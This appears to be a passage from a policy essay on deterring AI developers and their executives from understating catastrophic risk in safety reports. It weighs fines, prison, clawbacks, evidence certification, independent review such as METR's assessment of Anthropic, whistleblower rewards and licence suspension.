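The $5 million fine can deter only the head of safety, who has the least power over the company. But a fine that can take everything a person owns deters a founder more easily than a hired executive, because the founder has much more to lose relative to the gain.

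### Why prison is different

Prison can deter offenders who cannot afford a large fine. Shavell argued in 1985 that the state should use prison rather than fines alone when offenders have few assets compared with the harm, are likely to escape punishment, gain a lot from the offence, and risk harm that is both serious and likely. A profitable lie about a catastrophic risk meets most of these conditions, though the harm may be unlikely. Polinsky and Shavell would still use fines first, because prisons cost money and prisoners cannot do useful work.

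A company's own discipline cannot replace the threat of legal penalties for executives. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in 1993 that dismissal is often the worst punishment an employer can impose, so legal penalties for employees may be worthwhile even when the company itself is liable.

If the chance of conviction is 2%, an executive who stands to gain $1 billion and cares only about average outcomes would be deterred only if prison seemed at least as bad as losing $50 billion. Few people weigh money against freedom that way. For someone with $20 billion, another billion is a 5% gain, like $50,000 to someone with $1 million. Many people with $1 million would turn down $50,000 if taking it meant a 2% chance of several years in prison.

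Longer prison sentences may add less deterrence than legislators expect. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1999 that if the first years in prison hurt most, because of the disgrace and the shock, doubling the term less than doubles the deterrent. In that case, a regulator deters more by doubling the chance of conviction than by doubling the term.

Executives also still face the threat of prison after their company has lost everything. The Peanut Corporation of America went bankrupt in 2009 after its products caused a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths. The company had certified to customers that its products were free of dangerous bacteria when it had not tested them or when tests had found salmonella. Its owner, Stewart Parnell, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015.

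Like a fine, though, prison is a weak threat if only a catastrophe would expose the lie. An executive who expects to die in the worst disasters, or to win a race that would make courts irrelevant, may not fear prison at all.

### Who really pays the fine

A company can often reimburse its executives for what a lawsuit costs them. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows this for fines as well as damages in many cases, provided the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reason to think the conduct was unlawful. The company can also pay legal fees during the case. An executive convicted of a deliberate lie should not qualify, but most civil cases end in a settlement that doesn't determine whether the executive acted in good faith.

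The developer could easily reimburse an executive's fine. In the example, the false report adds $50 billion to the developer's value, and a $5 million fine is one ten-thousandth of that. A law could forbid reimbursement, and the SEC commonly makes executives promise not to seek it when they settle. But a developer could still pay an executive more in advance for accepting the risk.

Directors' and officers' insurance covers many of the remaining costs. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court makes a final finding of fraud, so executives who settle can remain covered. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 shareholder suits in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid damages or legal costs themselves. Executives who sign a report are more exposed than outside directors, who do not run the company.

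American law also shelters much personal wealth from creditors. Gilles (2006) argues in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that these protections, rather than poverty, make most Americans judgment-proof. The biggest protections cover income, homes, trusts and retirement funds, and bankruptcy can cancel many remaining debts. Gilles adds that liability insurance almost always excludes intentional wrongs, so victims of a deliberate lie may have neither insurance nor assets to collect from.

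These protections matter less when the government is the creditor. Bankruptcy does not cancel criminal fines or debts for securities fraud. The protections also do little for a founder whose billions are in shares of one listed company, since a court can easily find those shares. A head of safety who has a house and a pension can keep a larger fraction of their wealth from creditors.

### Pay that the company can take back

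Deferred pay works like a personal bond. The company promises an executive money or shares but releases them only after several years, and the executive forfeits them for signing a false report. Because the company has not yet handed them over, nobody has to trace them or recover them from a trust.

When the Financial Conduct Authority banned Staley in 2023, Barclays said he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and shares, about 16 times the fine he eventually had to pay. The hired chief executive in the table gains $40 million by understating the risk, so if a regulator exposes one false report in five, the executive must have $200 million at stake to be deterred. Five years of deferred pay at $40 million a year would provide that amount. But banks competing for staff dislike long deferral, and in October 2025 the Bank of England cut the longest waiting period for senior bankers' bonuses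 from eight years to four.

Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can recover a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares from a chief executive or chief financial officer if misconduct forces the company to correct its financial statements, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover up to three years of excess bonuses from executives after correcting their financial statements, and may not reimburse them. Neither rule applies when a company corrects a risk report, so legislators would need to extend the rules to cover those corrections.

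Founders are harder to reach this way, because most of their wealth is in shares they already own. If a law made the founder in the example lock up $2 billion, a tenth of their $20 billion, the expected loss would exceed the $1 billion gain only if the chance of detection were more than 50%.

### When is a stated probability a lie?

If a finance chief reports $10 billion in cash when the bank holds $7 billion, the statement can be disproved with bank records. An executive's estimate of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is an opinion that no comparable record can disprove, so prosecutors would have to show what the executive believed to prove a crime.

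In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court set out how an opinion can mislead investors. An opinion can be false because the speaker does not hold it or because it contains a false fact. It can also mislead by omitting facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to be told. A developer that reported a 0.1% risk after "extensive testing" could break that rule if it didn't mention that half of the tests had failed to run.

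Suppose ten of a developer's safety staff estimate the yearly risk at between 0.05% and 5%, with a median of 1%, and the chief executive certifies a figure of 0.1%. That figure is within the range, and the chief executive may sincerely trust the more optimistic staff. The case that the certification was dishonest would be much stronger if the executive had used 1% when deciding how much insurance to buy, or had changed the team's figure to 0.1% the night before publication without giving a reason.

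Regulators could also ask for forecasts of more frequent events. If an executive signed 40 independent forecasts, each giving a 5% chance of a serious security failure, about two failures should occur. If 12 occurred, bad luck would be a very poor explanation, since the chance of that many would be less than one in 100,000 if the forecasts were accurate. But the record would show only that the forecasts were wrong. The executive might have been honest but badly overconfident, so a regulator would do better to reject the next report than to seek a prison sentence.

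### Signing for the evidence

An executive could instead certify facts that investigators can check. A certificate for an AI risk report might state that:

- the company ran every test on an agreed list, or the report names those it skipped and explains why
- the report includes all the important results, including failed tests and those that staff repeated to get a better score
- the safeguards were working as described on the day of signing
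- the executive asked the people who ran the tests whether they disagreed with the conclusions, and has attached their objections
- the report gives every estimate of catastrophic risk that staff prepared for it, along with the final figure
- after making these inquiries, the executive knows of no important finding that the report leaves out.

It is much easier to prove that an executive hid a test result than that they lied about what they believed. Under this certificate, the chief executive could still publish an estimate of 0.1% when the team's median was 1%, but readers would see both figures. A developer could avoid bad findings by running few tests, so someone outside the company would have to choose the agreed list of tests. Staff who knew that the regulator would read their estimates might lower them or stop writing them down.

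Certification rules should let executives admit that their company did not comply. New York's Department of Financial Services does this in its cybersecurity rules. Each year, the highest-ranking executive and the chief security officer of a regulated financial firm must either certify that the firm materially complied or admit in writing that it did not and say when it will fix the problems. An AI executive who can admit that three tests are unfinished has less reason to sign a false statement that they are complete.

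### Vague warnings, scapegoats and missing people

Personal penalties can make reports less useful even when they reduce false statements. If only understating a risk can lead to prison, a nervous executive may report 1% when the best estimate is 0.1%. A regulator could then no longer tell safer models from more dangerous ones. The head of safety has the strongest reason to inflate the figure, because someone else bears most of the cost of a delayed release. A founder has the opposite interest, so requiring both to sign may produce a better report than relying on either alone.

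Another defensive response is to list every danger without committing to any figure, as companies often do when they sell shares. Risks take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A regulator cannot tell from a list that long which risk is largest.

A company may also have someone junior sign, whom it can dismiss if something goes wrong. The British approach of assigning responsibilities in advance helps, provided the chief executive has to sign too. Otherwise the founder, with $1 billion to gain, can press for a low estimate of risk that the head of safety has to defend in court.

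Executives may protect themselves by not learning about problems. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed a fact was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech*, a 2011 patent case. An executive who merely fails to ask would not meet that test. A certificate can partly address this by having executives state that they asked a list of required questions, because signing without having asked them would be a false statement.

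Careful people who worry about being wrongly convicted may refuse the job, ask for more money or leave, while overconfident people will sign without much worry. The company could then end up with a less careful head of safety. A defence for reasonable mistakes made in good faith would reassure honest candidates, but it would also help some dishonest executives avoid punishment.

### What listed developers must tell investors

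Executives at several leading developers already risk personal liability for what they tell investors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed certified reports for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, began doing so after listing in June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors had to sign the registration statement for its November share offering. Anthropic's first Sarbanes-Oxley certificates will probably come with its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. OpenAI's executives sign no such certificates because the company is still unlisted.

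If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors who lose money can sue without proving that anyone lied. The company has almost no defence, but the directors and officers who signed can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. The damages cannot exceed what the public paid in the offering, about $81 billion for Anthropic.

These rules protect investors, and a risk can be enormous for the public but barely matter to shareholders. Suppose Anthropic reported a 0.01% yearly chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe when its executives believed the chance was 0.1%. The report would understate the expected harm to the public by $14.4 billion a year. If the catastrophe also wiped out a company worth $1.7 trillion, the report would understate shareholders' expected loss by about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.09% of their investment. A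 court might well decide that this difference was too small to matter to a reasonable investor, in which case the false figure would break no securities law.

### Proposals to punish people and companies

Most of the criminal proposals made in autumn 2026 concern harm rather than false reports. The best known is the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy. Murphy's office said in a news release carried by Targeted News Service that the bill would force developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

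The bill would extend America's main anti-hacking law to AI agents (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). People who operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy says executives could go to jail.

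The bill would not punish a false risk report in itself, and it could make a frank one riskier for the developer to write, because a report that a model is good at hacking would prove that the developer knew this. The words "should have known" reduce the advantage of staying silent, because a developer could be liable without proof that it knew.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers, which LaCasse reports he would apply to serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyberattacks. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but damages would again be limited to what the company can pay.

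Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties in September for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. The proposed penalties include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). According to *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (The Capitolist, 2026), his office had not released a full text, and legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session. Uthmeier acknowledged that the state cannot jail a company and said he was looking at what executives had done (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

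Florida's civil lawsuit from June comes closer to punishing false statements. The state is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, and alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to act on internal warnings, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. But the case concerns OpenAI's statements to parents and other customers about everyday harms, not statements to a regulator about catastrophes.

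Giorgos Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants to punish executives who release systems they know pose serious risks or who hide problems from regulators and the public (Tsetis 2026, *Giorgos Tsetis*). He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis previously ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements, and says that personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist and made sure problems reached him early. His experience is only one example, from a business whose products are much easier to test than an AI model. But the rule he supports could hurt his own investments, which makes his support more credible.

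| Law or proposal | Who could be punished | For what | Reports or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities law, in force | Listed companies, their officers and directors | False statements important to investors | Reports to investors |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents, and executives according to Murphy | Hacking by an agent | Harm |
| Florida's criminal proposal | Companies that own, control or distribute an AI product | Crimes in which the product takes part | Harm |
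| Florida's lawsuit | OpenAI and Altman | Presenting ChatGPT as safe despite warnings | Both, but for consumers |
| Tsetis's call | Executives | Releasing systems known to be dangerous, or hiding problems | Both |

AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House on 29 September. Roll Call reports that President Trump called the document "morally binding". Tsetis points out that the commitments are voluntary, so an executive who breaks them faces no legal penalty.

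An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to certify a developer's compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the criminal penalty before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, fines the company but doesn't require an executive's signature. New York may be able to require personal certification more easily, because the department that already collects signed cybersecurity certificates will also write the rules for the state's new AI law. Whether the department can require executives to certify AI risk reports depends on how broadly courts read its powers.

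## Inspection, whistleblowers and loss of permission to operate

Requiring developers to sign risk reports deters lying only if someone can detect the lies. Governments handle many other dangers by writing safety rules and sending inspectors, without waiting for a lawsuit. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when such rules work better than liability.

Two of the four considerations Shavell discussed favour rules. A safety rule binds even a judgment-proof firm. It also binds a firm that victims may never sue, perhaps because the harm takes decades to appear or has many possible causes. The other two usually favour liability. Courts cost money only after an accident, while inspectors cost money every year. And a firm usually knows more than a regulator about how dangerous its work is and what precautions would cost. A regulator without that knowledge will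 demand too much of some firms and too little of others.

An AI developer is judgment-proof against a catastrophe, but it knows far more about its models than any official does. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Shavell would treat a firm's superior knowledge as a reason to let it choose its own precautions, provided it could pay for all the harm. If the firm is judgment-proof, that knowledge is instead a reason to make it report what it knows, because a regulator would otherwise write rules without that information. But the regulator then depends on reports from a company that may profit from reassuring it.

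In a second paper that year, Shavell showed that combining a modest safety rule with liability can work better than either alone. The rule sets a minimum for firms that lawsuits do not deter, and liability gives unusually dangerous firms that can pay damages a reason to do more than the rule requires.

### Ten times the chance, a tenth of the penalty

Under the honesty condition, the penalty for a false report must be at least the gain from it divided by the chance of detection. For a gain of $10 billion:

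| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Share of a developer's $200bn in reachable assets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200bn | 100% |
| 10% | $100bn | 50% |
| 25% | $40bn | 20% |
| 50% | $20bn | 10% |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty from $200 billion to $20 billion. The smaller penalty would leave this developer in business, so a court might be more willing to impose it.

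Several methods can together catch about half of all false reports even if each catches far fewer. Suppose outside reviewers would catch 30% of them, whistleblowers 20%, and investigators reading the company's records 10%. If the three methods work independently, the chance that all of them miss a false report is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. In practice they would miss some of the same reports, so together they would catch fewer. For example, a developer that never wrote down a bad result would defeat both the reviewers and the investigators.

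Evidence from financial fraud suggests that 50% is ambitious. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. The estimate uses frauds that came to light after the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its clients had to hire new auditors who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Those companies had auditors, journalists and a regulator watching them, and their accounts could be checked against bank records.

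### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much access to the private version of a report can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

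METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. It calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

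Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model.

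A reader of the published report could not have done the same work. Even Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report to work from when they reviewed a different section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, although it removed nothing.

Readers of the November assessment still have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A committee of British MPs asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in her reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development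 at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### Why the finding does not show a lie

Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, so the public sentence was consistent with what the company believed. The company also gave METR the private version that exposed the difference. Its public report contained other awkward facts, including an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company did not have to make some of the more alarming disclosures. A firm trying to hide its risks would be unlikely to share this much with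 METR and the public.

The public version left out a doubt that would have made it less reassuring, but the good-faith exception in SB 53 would make that omission hard to penalize. Reviewers can therefore uncover misleading impressions much more often than courts could punish them. The chance of detection used to calculate a penalty includes only the cases that a regulator can prove.

The case is also weak evidence of how often METR would catch a developer that meant to deceive it. Anthropic invited METR and could refuse individual requests. A dishonest company could invite no one, or refuse the requests that would expose it.

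Timing also limits what such a review can do. METR published its findings about twelve weeks after the August report came out. If a developer had understated a risk to avoid a six-week delay, its model would have been on sale before anyone objected. Reviewers who finish before the report is published can prevent the developer from profiting from the understatement, instead of only helping to punish it afterwards. A later review can still lead a company to revise its report. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to update the public version.

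### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. It also notes that signatories of September's White House commitments promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company that can choose its reviewer can choose a lenient one, or drop a strict one the following year.

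Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

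An AI regulator could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second team would need the same access to the model and would have to agree with the first on what a test result meant. There may also be too few qualified evaluators to assign at random, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to.

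### Records and insiders

Reviewers and investigators need records that the developer cannot secretly change. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but a false report may be based on a test log or a draft that nobody meant to publish. A stronger rule would cover raw test results, earlier drafts and every internal estimate of the risk.

The regulator would not need to hold these secrets. A developer could compute a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send the codes to the regulator on the day it runs the test. If investigators later asked for the file, they could check it against the code. This would expose tampering with a recorded result, but not a test the developer never recorded.

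Employees can fill that gap because they know what the company chose not to write down. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, and requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a missing result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed national protection for AI whistleblowers in 2025. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

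Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee who owns shares in the company to expose a false report. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if the disclosure cut the price by a fifth, and might never work in the industry again. The US government pays whistleblowers in some other fields. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million.

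Such rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where the government is a major customer and rewards are often available, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with only 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

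California's fines are too small to fund rewards like these. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, much less than the employee in the example would lose. A reward capped at $50 million would take at most 0.25% of a $20 billion penalty. Large rewards would bring some mistaken or malicious tips, and a developer worried about tips might let fewer employees see its test results. That would make it harder for its own safety staff to notice a problem.

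### Losing permission to operate

Better detection deters lying only if the regulator can impose a large enough penalty. The small laboratory in an earlier example would be worth $6 billion after a successful lie and $3 billion after an honest report, but a court could collect only $1 billion from it, so no fine could make honesty more profitable than lying. If the regulator could close the laboratory, the owners would lose the full $6 billion, including the value of skills and plans that no court could sell. Lying would then pay only if the chance of detection were below 50%.

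Revoking a firm's permission to operate avoids the difficulty of collecting money, but under limited liability the owners still cannot lose more than the company is worth to them. A failing firm is therefore as hard to deter this way as with a fine that could take everything it has.

A shorter suspension works like a fine measured in weeks. Suppose an honest report would delay a model by six weeks, and each week off the market costs the developer the same amount. If the chance of detection is 50%, a proven lie has to keep the model off the market for twelve weeks to cancel the expected gain from lying. At 5%, it has to be 120 weeks, more than two years. If a proven lie led to only the same six-week delay as an honest report, the developer would lose nothing by lying.

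A licence also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. To collect a fine, a regulator must show that the report was false. If the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, it must submit evidence good enough to get that permission, so it no longer gains by skipping an awkward test. The United States already regulates nuclear plants and new medicines this way.

US agencies can also bar a dishonest contractor from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. This would hurt a defence supplier much more than a company selling mainly to consumers. A new law could let agencies order cloud companies to stop serving a developer that ignored a suspension.

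Boeing's experience shows that a suspension can cost far more than a fine. In 2021, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about 737 MAX software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, while the FAA's 20-month grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times as much. But the FAA grounded the aircraft because of the crashes, and the deception came to light too late to prevent them.

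### Why governments hesitate

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after regulators in China and Europe had done so. Closing an important company hurts its customers and workers, most of whom did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing an investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. Officials deciding whether to close an AI developer would have to consider the hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces that used its models every day.

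A severe penalty deters little if companies doubt that it will be imposed. Suppose the owners of a company worth $1.7 trillion think there is only a 1% chance that the government would close it permanently after catching it in a lie. Their expected loss if caught is $17 billion. A three-month suspension of the newest model might cost them only $30 billion, but if they are 90% sure that the government would impose it, their expected loss is $27 billion. A regulator may therefore deter more with a list of limited sanctions that apply automatically than with the power to close the company.

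The American government has shown it can act quickly. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick, of the website Techdirt, reports that the government acted because of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted it. At least one large backer was therefore willing to report a danger even though doing so could reduce the value of its investment. Anthropic survived the shutdown and went public five months later.

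It also showed why many people distrust such a power. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) argues that the true cause was an old political grudge. That is one hostile commentator's reading of officials' remarks, but developers who merely suspect it could be right have a reason to understate risk. If a company believes that an honest report of high risk carries a 20% chance of a politically motivated suspension costing $50 billion, the report costs it $10 billion on average. The fear alone would therefore create the $10 billion gain from understating risk that the regulator was trying to deter. Published criteria, a quick appeal to a court and a time limit on emergency orders would reduce the fear, but they would also slow the response to genuine emergencies.

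### Proposals in Washington

American officials can already compel some evidence. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October as part of a widening investigation of AI safety. The journalist Kelsey Piper has urged Congress to subpoena the company for what METR could not publish.

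Several proposals would make such oversight routine, but Congress has passed none of them. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The power to ask for proof would help a regulator more than waiting for a report, provided developers faced a real sanction for refusing.

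Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers. Making it easier to sue would raise the chance that a developer has to pay damages, but would not increase how much it can pay.

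Anthropic has been promoting its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. These thresholds are close to those in SB 53. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition would be hard to meet unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and set the fee.

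The bill combines both remedies, since evaluators would look for the danger and officials could block the release. But a leading developer is helping to write the rules that would govern it and its smaller rivals. A single department with the power to block models would also be an obvious target for lobbying. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because the agency had too few engineers. An AI regulator that could not match developers' salaries might end up in the same position.

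### Cost, secrecy and foreign rivals

Reviewing a leading developer need not be expensive for the company. METR's eleven-week review took about half a year of one person's work. Even 50 full-time reviewers at $1 million each would cost 0.06% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its October 2026 rate. The time engineers spend answering the reviewers' questions would cost more, and waiting for approval could cost more still. A small laboratory could not afford 50 reviewers, so a regulator would have to limit the closest scrutiny to the most capable models or pay for it from fees based on revenue.

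Developers have a better argument about secrecy. If reviewers learn how one company speeds up its research, a leak could help every competitor, including foreign ones that American inspectors can't visit. Byrne's request for a confidential copy suggests a compromise in which officials would see the evidence and the public would see only the conclusions. This would protect the secrets better than publishing the evidence, but the public would have to trust the officials as well as the company.

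Foreign competition is a more serious problem for suspensions than for bonds. If American regulators stop one developer for three months, a rival abroad can use the time to catch up. As with bonds, a country can apply the same rule to foreign companies that sell to its residents, but not easily to those that publish their models for anyone to download. Inspection has less of this drawback, because a developer that passes can keep working throughout.
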